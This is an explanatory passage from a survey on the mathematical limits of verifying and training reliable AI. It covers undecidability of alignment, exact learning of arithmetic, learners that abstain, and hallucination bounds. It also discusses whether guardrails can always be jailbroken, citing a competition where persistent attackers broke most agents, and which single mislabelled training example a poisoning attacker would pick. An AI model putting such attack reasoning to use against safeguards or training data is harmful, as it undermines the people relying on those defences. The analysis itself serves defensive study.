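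The proof adapts Alan Turing's 1937 argument about the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a program eventually stops. In the simplest case, *A* is a system that always finishes and gives the same answer to the same input. A program *G* runs *A* on *G*'s own code, then loops forever if *A* answers that *G* halts and stops at once otherwise.

If *A* answers "halts", *G* runs forever and *A* is wrong. If *A* answers "doesn't halt", *G* halts and *A* is wrong. An accurate *A* must therefore abstain, and then *G* halts. Anyone who trusts *A* can use this reasoning to prove that *G* halts, so a person can solve a problem that *A* can't.

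*A* is accurate throughout but has to abstain, so the theorem doesn't show that *A* must make a mistake. People face the same limit when a question concerns their own answers. If a person is asked "Will you answer no to this?" and stays silent, the correct answer is no, but the person can't say so without making it wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior, unlike the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who used Gödel's work to argue that no machine can match the human mind. A second system could easily solve *G*, but it would fail on a new program built around it.

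The same construction also limits speed on finite problems. For any time limit *T*, there is a program that doesn't halt within *T* steps, and people who trust *A* have a short proof of this. But *A* can't reach the same conclusion in much less than *T* steps. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for deciding whether a program ever enters a harmful state, and for systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers. Even if those probabilities may be off by 0.25, the system always abstains on some program that provably halts at least 99 percent of the time.

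These are all worst cases, using problems that contain a copy of the system or a call to it. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of useful problems. They speculate that such calls may not be implausible when AI systems have general-purpose capabilities. For example, an AI might have to vet software that calls the same AI.

According to *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024), an AI that never abstains and that treats differently worded versions of a problem alike will be wrong infinitely often, even in basic arithmetic. The paper proposes letting the AI answer "I don't know" to avoid this.

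### Rice's theorem

Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader version. A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input and not on how its code is written, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property for all programs. Computer scientists call such problems *undecidable*.

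Safety properties are usually semantic. One example is never outputting a command to delete the user's files. Suppose a checker could decide this property for every program. To find out whether a program *Q* halts on an input *w*, someone could write a new program that runs *Q* on *w* and, if *Q* finishes, outputs the delete command. The new program is unsafe exactly when *Q* halts on *w*, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

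The theorem concerns checkers that must give a correct verdict on every program. Each such checker fails on some program, but that doesn't mean there is a program whose safety nobody can prove. For example, a program that ignores its input and prints "hello" never outputs the delete command, and its one line of code is enough to prove this.

A *sound checker* accepts a program or proof only if it is correct, and may reject anything it can't verify. Rice's theorem permits such checkers. Compilers for strictly typed programming languages work this way. They reject some programs that would have run correctly, and programmers rewrite the code in a form the compiler can verify. An engineer needs to verify only the program being built, not an arbitrary one, and can design it so that a proof is possible.

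Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, draw the same conclusion for AI. They use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a given standard. But developers can build infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. Melo and colleagues therefore want alignment to come from the architecture, along with a guarantee that the system always halts.

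Many neural networks already meet the halting condition. An image classifier with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations and stops. If it takes greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, it has about 10^1,888 possible inputs. Running it on all of them would in principle decide any question about its outputs, but would take far too much computation.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

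Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting attention to finite machines doesn't solve the problem. Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita applies this to hardware and concludes that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property holds across all possible finite configurations. He concedes that checking one fixed finite configuration is decidable, although the check may take impractically long in the worst case. This concession is large because companies deploy particular systems on particular machines.

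The paper's newer result concerns AI systems that modify their own code. It represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will preserve its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of preserving safety. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general.

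The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the modification rule adds one to whatever number a program outputs, and call a program safe if it always answers and never outputs 1,000. A program that always outputs 999 is safe and its successor isn't, so the theorem applies. But if the first program always outputs 1,001, its successors will output 1,002, 1,003 and so on, so it is easy to prove that the program will always be safe even though it changes forever.

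More realistically, a system could adopt new code only after a sound checker accepts a proof that the code is safe. Gumbau Mezquita notes that a system of this kind has to wait for each check and must forgo safe changes whose proofs are too long or too hard to find.

Another theorem in the paper shows that any verifier which observes a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs can miss a violation, because the system might behave well on those inputs and badly on others. This is a sound warning about testing, but Gumbau Mezquita wrongly extends it to every verifier that finishes in finite time. A verifier can also read the code. A proof that a sorting routine works covers infinitely many lists, and a computer can check the proof in seconds without sorting any of them.

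### Guardrails and Gödel

*Guardrails* are the filters and rules that developers put around a language model to prevent harmful outputs, such as bomb-making instructions. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) sets out to prove that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. NIST announced it in June as a mathematical proof that there will always be some prompt that gets an AI system to disregard its rules.

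The setting is a policy that forbids an infinite set of prompts, and a checker that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof. According to the main theorem, for every checker there is a true statement that it can't verify. Vassilev adapts a 1974 argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which again uses Kolmogorov complexity:

1. For a forbidden prompt *x* and a number *n*, let *T* be the statement that every program which prints *x* is longer than *n* bits. For any *n*, this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer.
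2. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of *T* for some *x*, and then prints that *x*.
3. This program has to store *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, plus a fixed amount of code. For large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits.
4. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than *n* bits would have printed *x*, and *T* would be false. So the checker never accepts a proof of *T*, even for the prompts where it is true.

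The checker can't verify how compressible a prompt is. Vassilev infers that some harmful prompts will get past any policy, but a filter can block a prompt without knowing its Kolmogorov complexity. For example, a policy against every prompt containing the word "bomb" forbids infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, yet a one-line filter enforces it perfectly.

The argument from the theorem to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's guardrails, therefore rests on an analogy with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev says in NIST's announcement that adding a guardrail for each new attack is like adding an axiom for each unprovable truth, and there is always another. That may well be true of guardrails in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

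Vassilev also states a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. The proof of this version has a gap. In one of its two cases, the statement *T* is false, and Vassilev treats the theorem as satisfied because no checker can prove a false statement. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't prove.

A better reason to doubt guardrails is the ambiguity of language, which Vassilev describes. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a request for history, for cryptography teaching or for help with a crime, and the words alone may not determine which. The filter lacks information, as it did for the newsletter that some subscribers wanted and others marked as spam. Vassilev also cites experimental evidence from a large public competition in 2025, in which most individual attacks on AI agents failed, but attackers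 who kept trying eventually broke almost every agent.

In its announcement, NIST advises developers to search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails as they find them, and prepare to limit the damage when one succeeds. The aim is to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have. This is good advice for any system whose policy nobody can state precisely, and it doesn't depend on Gödel's theorems.

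## Neural networks that learn arithmetic exactly

Arithmetic lacks the ambiguity that weakens guardrails. Every sum has exactly one right answer, and a few lines of code specify it for numbers of any length. Addition is therefore a good test of whether training can produce a system that is right on every input. Neural networks often add well at the lengths they trained on but make mistakes on longer numbers.

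György and colleagues at Google DeepMind blame such failures on the goal of training. Developers minimize a model's average loss on data from some distribution, find a benchmark where the model does badly, add more data and train again. The researchers argue that for deductive reasoning the goal should instead be exact learning over all well-formed inputs. Their examples include applying tax law and calculating insurance payouts, as well as arithmetic.

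### Worst-case loss and statistical shortcuts

Let ℓ((*x*, *y*), θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on input *x* when *y* is a correct answer. The quantity to minimize in exact learning is

$$L^*(\theta)=\sup_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}\big[\,\ell((x,y),\theta)\,\big]$$

The expectation matters only for inputs with more than one acceptable answer. A sum has only one, so if each mistake counts as 1, *L*\* is the worst-case error.

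*L*\* equals the highest average loss over all input distributions, because no average exceeds its largest term and a distribution can put all its probability on the worst input. Developers of a general-purpose system don't know which distribution their users will produce, so György and colleagues conclude that these developers are already implicitly trying to minimize the worst-case loss.

A *statistical shortcut* is a rule that does well on the training distribution but has a large worst-case loss, for example as large as that of random guessing. Shortcuts can arise even in very simple problems, such as comparing two 32-bit numbers with a linear classifier. The classifier multiplies each input bit by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. With suitable weights, the total equals the left number minus the right one. A threshold of 0 then gives the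 rule "left is at least as large as right", and a threshold of 1 gives "left is larger than right".

These two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens for one random pair in 4.3 billion. Random examples therefore rarely show which rule is right, as with the spam rules that differed on one message in a billion. Both rules are almost perfectly accurate on average, but one of them is wrong on every pair of equal numbers.

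György and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the number of examples. Let *p* be the smallest probability with which two rules in the class disagree on a random input. With fewer than 1/(2*p*) random examples, every learner has at least a 1 in 4 chance of getting some rule in the class wrong. For two rules that disagree with probability *p*, *n* examples all miss the disagreement with probability at least 1 − *np*, which is more than 1/2. If the examples miss it, the learner returns the same answer whichever of the two rules is true, so it is wrong for at least one of them. Its failure probabilities for the two rules therefore add up to at least 1/2, and the larger is at least 1/4. For 32-bit numbers, the bound is 2.1 billion examples.

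A particular learner might still succeed on a particular rule. For example, a program that always applies the rule "at least as large" needs no data. György and colleagues close part of this gap with a second theorem about *symmetric* learners, which have no built-in preference between certain versions of a problem. An ordinary fully connected network, trained from random weights, treats all input positions alike and the labels yes and no alike. Swapping the two numbers, and swapping the labels too, turns "at least as large" into "larger". The network must do equally well on both rules, so the lower bound applies to each. Transformers distinguish positions, but before training they treat the symbols 0 and 1 alike, and swapping those symbols along with the labels has the same effect.

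The bound doesn't apply to well-chosen examples. A teacher who includes a pair of equal numbers reveals the difference at once. György and colleagues prove that, for any linear classifier on *d* bits, some set of at most 2*d* + 2 examples leads the maximum-margin classifier, a standard method, to exactly the right rule. For two 32-bit numbers, that is at most 130 examples. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, approaches the same classifier, but very slowly in their simulations.

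### Objections to exact learning as a goal

One objection is that current methods keep improving and may become exact, or close enough, without making exactness the goal. György and colleagues accept that this could happen, but argue that even a very unlikely mistake can be unacceptable as societies give AI systems more agency. They also argue that making exactness the explicit goal should speed up progress.

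Another objection is that nobody could confirm that a network had learned an operation exactly. Even comparing two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, too many to test. György and colleagues suggest formal verification and deliberate searches for failures, and add that exact learning is worth pursuing even where it is hard to confirm. That is a fair reason to do the research, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to rely on a finished system, since they can't tell an exact model that nobody can verify from one with a rare flaw.

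A third group of critics would leave the reasoning to conventional software and use learning only to guide a search or to translate questions into formal language. György and colleagues agree that this works when the input is already formal, as in chess. But for questions in ordinary language, the learned translator must also be flawless, and they cite one that was right 76 percent of the time on familiar kinds of problems and 46 percent of the time on unfamiliar ones.

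A transformer trained to write out each deduction in simple logic puzzles scored 100 percent on new puzzles of the kind it trained on and 99.9 percent on puzzles from a different generator. This is a large improvement over training on answers alone, but the model still isn't exact.

### A proof that training can find addition

Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, prove that training on steps can be exact, under strong conditions. Their networks learn single steps of an algorithm, and an ordinary loop runs them again and again. To add two binary numbers *p* and *q*, the state contains the bits of both and a carry bit *c* for each column. Four rules apply in every column:

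| If the column has | Then in the next state |
|---|---|
| *p* = 0 and *q* = 1 | *p* is 1 |
| *p* = 1 and *q* = 0 | *p* is 1 |
| *p* = 1 and *q* = 1 | *c* is 1 |
| *c* = 1 | *q* is 1 in the column to the left (in the last column, *c* stays 1) |

All matching rules act at once, and any bit that no rule sets becomes 0. For numbers of ℓ bits, the answer is ready after 2ℓ steps. It consists of the leftmost carry followed by the bits of *p*. Here is 3 + 1, or 11 + 01 in binary:

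| Step | *p* | *q* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 01 | 00 |
| 1 | 10 | 00 | 01 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 00 |
| 3 | 00 | 00 | 10 |
| 4 | 00 | 00 | 10 |

In step 1, the right column has two 1s and produces a carry. Step 2 moves this carry into the left column of *q*. The left column now has two 1s, so step 3 produces another carry, and step 4 preserves it. The leftmost carry is 1 and *p* is 00, so the answer is 100, which is 4.

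The training set for adding ℓ-bit numbers contains each rule once for each column, which makes 4ℓ examples. For 10-bit numbers that is 40 examples, while there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 pairs of numbers to add. Multiplication takes 21ℓ examples and up to 4ℓ² + 3ℓ steps, which is 210 examples and up to 430 steps for 10-bit numbers.

An encoder converts each state into a vector before the network processes it. Each of the 4ℓ rules has its own direction, at right angles to all the others. A training input points in only one of these directions, and its label lists the bits that the rule sets. In use, several rules usually match at once, so the encoder adds their directions and scales the sum to length one. The network has to generalize to these combinations because it was trained only on single rules.

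The proof concerns networks with one hidden layer in the limit where that layer becomes infinitely wide. In this limit, a theory called the *neural tangent kernel* gives an exact formula for what gradient descent produces. For a given input, each output of the trained network is a Gaussian random variable, and the randomness comes from the network's random initial weights. Thanks to the encoding, the mean of each output bit has a simple form:

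$$\mu = w_1\cdot(\text{matching rules that set the bit})\;+\;w_0\cdot(\text{other rules that set the bit})$$

Here *w*₁ is positive and *w*₀ is zero or slightly negative. If the bit should be 0, no matching rule sets it, so the mean is at most zero. If it should be 1, exactly one matching rule sets it, and the mean is positive as long as the other rules don't outweigh that one. For addition, at most one other rule interferes, and Back de Luca and colleagues prove that it never outweighs the matching rule. Rounding positive outputs to 1 and the rest to 0 should therefore give the right bits.

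A single network is too noisy for this. In the first step of 3 + 1, the formulas give a mean of about 0.56 for the new carry and 0.55 for the left bit of *p*. For most of the bits that should be 0, the mean is only −0.01 or −0.02, and a typical network deviates from its mean by about 0.09. It would often round a 0 up to 1. The remedy is to train many networks from different random weights and round the average of their outputs. With 5,000 networks, the typical deviation falls to about 0.0013. (One bit needs separate treatment. No rule ever sets the rightmost bit of *q*, so its mean is exactly zero, and the surrounding program should simply hold it at 0.)

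For one input and one step, with *k′* rules and a permitted failure probability δ′, the number of networks must satisfy

$$N\ \ge\ 8\,\max\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\,\ln\frac{2k'}{\delta'}$$

where σ² is the variance of a single network's output. This number grows like the square of the bit length. The variance and the weakest means both shrink like 1/ℓ, so σ²/μ² grows like ℓ.

The guarantee must also hold at every step for every pattern of matching rules that the 4^ℓ possible pairs of numbers can produce. Dividing the total failure probability δ among these cases makes the logarithm grow roughly in proportion to ℓ as well, so doubling the bit length requires about four times as many networks.

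The remaining failure probability, δ, comes from the random initial weights, not from the sums that users enter. With probability at least 1 − δ, training produces an ensemble that adds every pair of numbers correctly. Such an ensemble makes no errors however many sums a user enters, even if an adversary chooses the numbers. For 10-bit numbers, someone could also test the trained ensemble on all 1,048,576 pairs. If every answer were right, the test would certify the ensemble as correct, and δ would no longer matter.

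The theorem covers infinitely wide networks, but real ones are finite. Back de Luca and colleagues tested finite networks only on permutations, which rearrange bits, using ensembles of networks with 50,000 hidden units each. A longer input also needs a larger network and new training. For a fixed memory size, their results extend to a computer with a single instruction, which subtracts one memory cell from another, stores the result, and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is negative. With enough memory, that instruction is sufficient for any computation.

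### How much the encoding supplies

To choose the right direction, the encoder must already identify which rule applies, for example by recognizing that a column contains a 1 and a 0. Every rule is also in the training set, so a lookup table with 40 rows could replace the whole ensemble for 10-bit addition, with no training and no δ. Whoever prepares the data has to know how to add, and Back de Luca and colleagues list this explicit access to the instructions among their limitations.

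*Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) gives a general construction that converts essentially any circuit into a neural network. On a digital computer, the network reproduces the circuit exactly, even when a number overflows. Networks can therefore represent addition, and much else, without error. But the construction starts from a known circuit and doesn't show that training would find the network's weights.

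Training sometimes provably fails to find an exact solution, even when the network can represent one. A small network can compute the parity function, which reports whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd. But according to *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026), no number of steps polynomial in the input size is enough for gradient descent to learn the class of functions that such networks represent. This is a worst-case result, so most functions in the class may still be easy to learn, and it doesn't cover the stochastic version of gradient descent that developers normally use. Training can also destroy an exact solution. György and colleagues cite an experiment in which a transformer started with weights that solved a logic problem exactly, but stopped doing so during further training.

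In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition algorithm directly into the weights of two small language models instead of training them to add. In all ten sessions, the modified model got every test sum right, up to 30 digits, while a copy fine-tuned on the same practice material lost accuracy as the numbers grew. But the test doesn't prove exactness, because random numbers rarely contain certain long runs of digits, and the test could miss errors on them.

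### Numbers longer than any in training

A model *length-generalizes* if it handles inputs of any length after training on short ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that larger models and more examples often don't improve length generalization. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) derives bounds under which a few long training strings can help more than many short ones. With special formats and position markers, transformers can typically do arithmetic on numbers two to seven times as long as those in training.

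*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) got much further by giving a small network a grid of cells to work on, like squared paper. At each step the network reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring cell. The grid grows as needed, so long numbers don't have to fit in the network's memory. The training data are recordings of a hand-written program doing sums in this way. They show what the program read, wrote and did next, but not its internal state, which the network has to learn. These recordings give the network less help than Back de Luca and colleagues provide, but much more than a list of sums and answers would.

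After training on 250 recordings of decimal additions with at most 3 digits, some networks correctly added numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest in the test. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up entirely of 9s takes about 50 million consecutive correct steps. Multiplication worked for numbers of up to 1,000 digits after training on numbers of at most 5 digits. Another network, with 4,335 parameters, learned to run other programs written on the paper, including five that weren't in its training data.

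Passing such tests doesn't prove that a network is right at every length. Papazov and colleagues constructed a faulty controller for binary addition that matches the correct program on all inputs of up to 3 digits but stops too early on longer ones. The training data can't rule out this controller, and the networks avoided it only because gradient descent happened to favour better rules. Papazov and colleagues also prove that no general method can compute a sufficient test length for every pair of such controllers.

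The researchers extracted a small table of states and transitions from each trained network and proved that the table carries out the algorithm correctly for inputs of any length. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers verified them, using programs to check the individual transitions. Each table therefore has a hard guarantee, but the network it came from has one only if the network's internal states always stay close enough to the table's states. Experiments support this condition but don't prove it. Anyone who needs the guarantee can run the table instead of the network.

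### Long arithmetic in current language models

Language models learn arithmetic mostly from text, without any of this structure. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits. Every model that did not run code became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer. Most errors came from misaligning the two numbers or from mishandling a carry where a column adds up to 9 or 10. The carry errors looked independent of one another. If a model makes one with probability *p* at each such column, it gets a sum with *n* such columns right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Random 100-digit numbers have about 19 such columns, so an error rate of 1 percent per column would make roughly one sum in six wrong.

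Models have improved quickly since then. In May 2025, no model tested in *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check, could solve its hardest problem, a product of two 9-digit numbers. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every product right. Accuracy depends heavily on whether a model can write out its working. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solved over 90 percent of 3-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but even the leading models could not solve 5-digit ones. Written steps don't always help weaker models, though. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), the open-weight model Qwen3-32B got 26 percent of 35-digit sums right when it answered directly and 14 percent when it worked step by step.

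*Sketchpad* (2026) compared eleven models on 220 problems, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers of up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 correctly. Its three errors, on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits, looked just like its correct answers, so a user would have no warning.

A small model built for the comparison got all 220 right, and its steps are certified. At each step it reads only a limited part of an external memory, and nothing else passes from one step to the next. It can therefore encounter only a finite number of cases, however long the numbers are. Adding one column, for instance, involves two digits and a possible carry, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. Checking every case shows that the model will be right at any length, provided that the surrounding software stores and retrieves the digits correctly. The same method can't certify a model that reads its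 own earlier steps, as language models do when they reason in writing, because no finite set of tests would be enough.

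## Learners that may decline to answer, and why language models guess

Some learners can warn a user when they might be wrong, which GPT-6.1 Sol did not do when it got the three sums wrong. These learners keep track of which inputs their examples don't settle, and decline to answer on those inputs. Under the right assumptions, such a learner generalizes to new inputs and never gives a wrong answer.

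### Answering only where all rules agree

Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is yes if the number is at least some threshold *t* and no otherwise. The learner doesn't know *t*, but it has 999 labelled examples, drawn uniformly at random. Let *a* be the largest example labelled no and *b* the smallest labelled yes. Every threshold that fits the data is above *a* and at most *b*, so the answer must be no for inputs up to *a* and yes for inputs from *b* upwards. Between *a* and *b*, the answer depends on which of these thresholds is correct, so the learner abstains.

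Its answers are always right, because *t* is itself one of the thresholds that fit the data, and the learner answers only where all of them agree. It also abstains very little. The probability that no example lies within a distance *s* above *t* is (1 − *s*)^999, which makes the average distance to the nearest example above *t* about 1/1000. The same holds below *t*, so the average share of inputs on which the learner abstains is

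$$\frac{1}{1000}+\frac{1}{1000}=0.2\%$$

A learner that had to answer every input could place its threshold halfway between *a* and *b*, and it would be wrong on only about 0.05 percent of inputs on average. But if later inputs all fall in the wrong part of the gap, it is wrong every time, while the cautious learner abstains every time and makes no mistakes.

The cautious learner's correctness requires only realizability and correct labels. It holds under any shift in the distribution of inputs, and an unlucky training set only widens the gap. The distribution affects only the abstention rate, so the 0.2 percent figure is a statistical guarantee, while the guarantee on the answers is a hard one. The hard guarantee fails if the threshold moves after training, because the old examples then describe a different rule.

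In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) gave an early definition of this kind of learning. They call a learner *reliable* if the program it produces answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and its yes and no answers are always correct. A learner whose program always answers "I don't know" would be reliable too, so they also require that, with high probability, the program rarely abstains. Their example is the tax definition of a dependent, which is too complicated to learn all at once. A teacher breaks it into simple parts, such as "is under 19 or in college", and teaches one part per lesson. For each part, the learner keeps every formula that fits the examples, and it uses the part in later lessons only on cases where all those formulas agree. The finished program might answer "I don't know" about a great-great-great-granddaughter, but it won't misclassify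 her.

Rivest and Sloan assume that the inputs come from a fixed distribution. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, let an adversary choose every input and limit the total number of abstentions instead. Each time the learner abstains, it receives the correct answer and deletes the remaining rules that were wrong on that input. There is always at least one such rule, so a learner that starts with |*H*| rules abstains at most |*H*| − 1 times.

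One of their examples is a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is there without another, the peacemaker. With ten patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, and 1,024 possible groups of patrons on a given night. The learner abstains on at most 89 nights, however long the bar stays open, and predicts correctly on all the others.

### When the learner abstains on almost everything

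El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, prove that no learner can guarantee zero errors and answer more often than one that answers wherever all consistent rules agree. If it answered an input on which two consistent rules disagree, the rule that contradicts its answer might be the true one. For a finite class *H* and a finite set of inputs *X*, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ over *m* random examples,

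$$\text{abstention rate}\ \le\ \frac{(\ln 2)\min\{|H|,|X|\}+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

The PAC bound on errors contains the logarithm of the number of rules, but this bound contains the number itself, or the number of inputs if that is smaller. For the spam filter with twenty facts, about 2,900 examples were enough to keep the error rate below 1 percent. For an abstention rate below 1 percent, this formula gives about 73 million examples, although only 1,048,576 different messages exist. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that for some classes this bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

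In the spam filter example, suppose the true rule marks only one of the 1,048,576 possible messages as spam, and that message arrives last. For each new message, a rule that marks only that message as spam fits everything the learner has seen, so the learner abstains on all 1,048,575 legitimate messages. The method that started with all forty requirements makes at most 21 mistakes on the same problem, because it can guess "legitimate" when in doubt. Li and colleagues point out that this gap between mistakes and abstentions can grow exponentially with the number of facts.

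With infinitely many possible rules, the learner may abstain on every new input. El-Yaniv and Wiener take inputs from two arcs that bulge towards each other, with a straight line between them separating yes from no. However many examples the learner has seen, for each new point there is a line that labels all the examples correctly but cuts that point off from its neighbours on the same arc. The learner can't rule that line out, so it abstains on everything outside its training set, even though an ordinary classifier would be almost perfect. This result depends on an unusual distribution. For inputs from a mixture of bell curves, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the learner answers a guaranteed share of inputs.

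A learner that is allowed a few errors can abstain much less often. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) considers a rule that labels inputs yes inside some unknown interval and no elsewhere. If all the training examples are labelled no, the interval could lie in any gap between them, so a learner that must never be wrong can't answer any new input. The paper instead allows a small error rate, and lets the test inputs come from any source, including an adversary who knows the trained classifier.

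Such an adversary can find one input that the classifier gets wrong and submit it again and again. To defend against this, the learner must examine a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding where to abstain. The algorithm, called Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier *h* in the usual way.
2. Search the hypothesis class for another rule that agrees with *h* on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
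3. Abstain wherever the two rules differ, and repeat until no such rule is left.

With high probability, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets wrong, plus the share of inputs from the training distribution on which it abstains, is at most about √(*d*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here *d* is the VC dimension and *n* is the number of examples of each kind. Halving the limit takes four times as many examples, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. The limit doesn't cover abstentions on test inputs, because a learner should reject most of them if they look nothing like the training data. When a variant of the algorithm trained on lower-case letters was tested on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters, most of the letters it rejected were capitals.

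Abstention also works only when someone else can act instead. An agent might consult a human mentor, but an aircraft's braking system doesn't have that option.

### What one wrong label does

Suppose one of the 999 labels in the threshold problem is wrong. In 997 of the 999 possible cases, the wrong label contradicts another example, so no threshold fits the data. The learner can then detect that an assumption has failed, but it has no consistent rules left to answer with.

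Mislabeling either of the two examples nearest to *t* is more dangerous. If the nearest one below *t* is labeled yes, the data still look consistent, and the learner wrongly answers yes for every input between that example and *t*. An attacker who could change a single label would choose one of these two.

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) fixes this by having the learner state, with each answer, what share of the training data can be corrupt. The answer is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule is in the class and no more than that share is corrupt, even if the attacker targeted that input. To guarantee this, the learner answers only where all rules with few enough errors on the data agree, rather than wherever the rules with no errors agree. For the threshold, if the data are in fact clean, tolerating one corrupt example among 999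 roughly doubles the average abstention rate to 0.4 percent, and tolerating nine raises it to 2 percent.

None of this helps if the class contains no perfect rule. Wiener and El-Yaniv write in *Agnostic Selective Classification* that a learner that may abstain can still match the best rule in the class wherever it answers, so any answer it gives is wrong when that rule is wrong.

### Why base models make up facts

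Language models often give plausible but false answers, which researchers call *hallucinations*, when they could have declined to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) explains part of this. It applies to *base models*, which have completed only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It concerns arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. The theorem assumes that the training documents are i.i.d. and contain no errors, that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that every statement missing from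 the training data is equally likely to be true.

The theorem also uses a special sense of *calibrated*. Take all the statements that a model generates with some probability *z*. The model is calibrated if, for every *z*, those statements also have an average probability of *z* in the text it learned from. The argument then has three steps:

1. Some true facts never made it into the training data. The chance that the next document states one of them is called the *missing mass*. A good estimate of it, which goes back to Alan Turing, is the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If many facts have turned up only once so far, many others have probably not turned up yet.
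2. Real text gives these unseen facts a total probability equal to the missing mass, so a calibrated model must give roughly that much probability to unseen statements.
3. The training data don't show which unseen statements are true, and nearly all of them are false. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods.

With *n* training documents, the result is that with probability at least 99 percent,

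$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \text{share of facts seen once}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

This bound is useless for birthdays because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term alone subtracts 82 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues prove a sharper version that also covers questions and allows "I don't know" as an answer. If a model trains on a billion examples about birthdays, and 20 percent of them are the only example that gives a particular person's birthday, a calibrated model will answer at least 19 percent of birthday questions incorrectly. They also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to 20 percent, so the bound is nearly exact.

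Their more general result links making false statements to failing to recognize them. Let *V* be the set of valid outputs and *E* the set of plausible but false ones. Any base model can serve as a classifier that calls an output valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Test this classifier on a mixture of half real text and half random falsehoods, and call its error rate err_IIV, for "Is it valid?". Then the model's own rate of false outputs satisfies

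$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{IIV}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\text{miscalibration}$$

In the proof, twice the classifier's error rate equals the share of falsehoods above the cut-off plus the share of real text at or below it. The model generates each falsehood above the cut-off with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, so the first share is at most the chance that it generates one of them. The second share equals the chance that the model generates something at or below the cut-off, to within the miscalibration. Outputs at or below the cut-off are false, except for valid ones with a total probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|.

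### The premise that abstention removes

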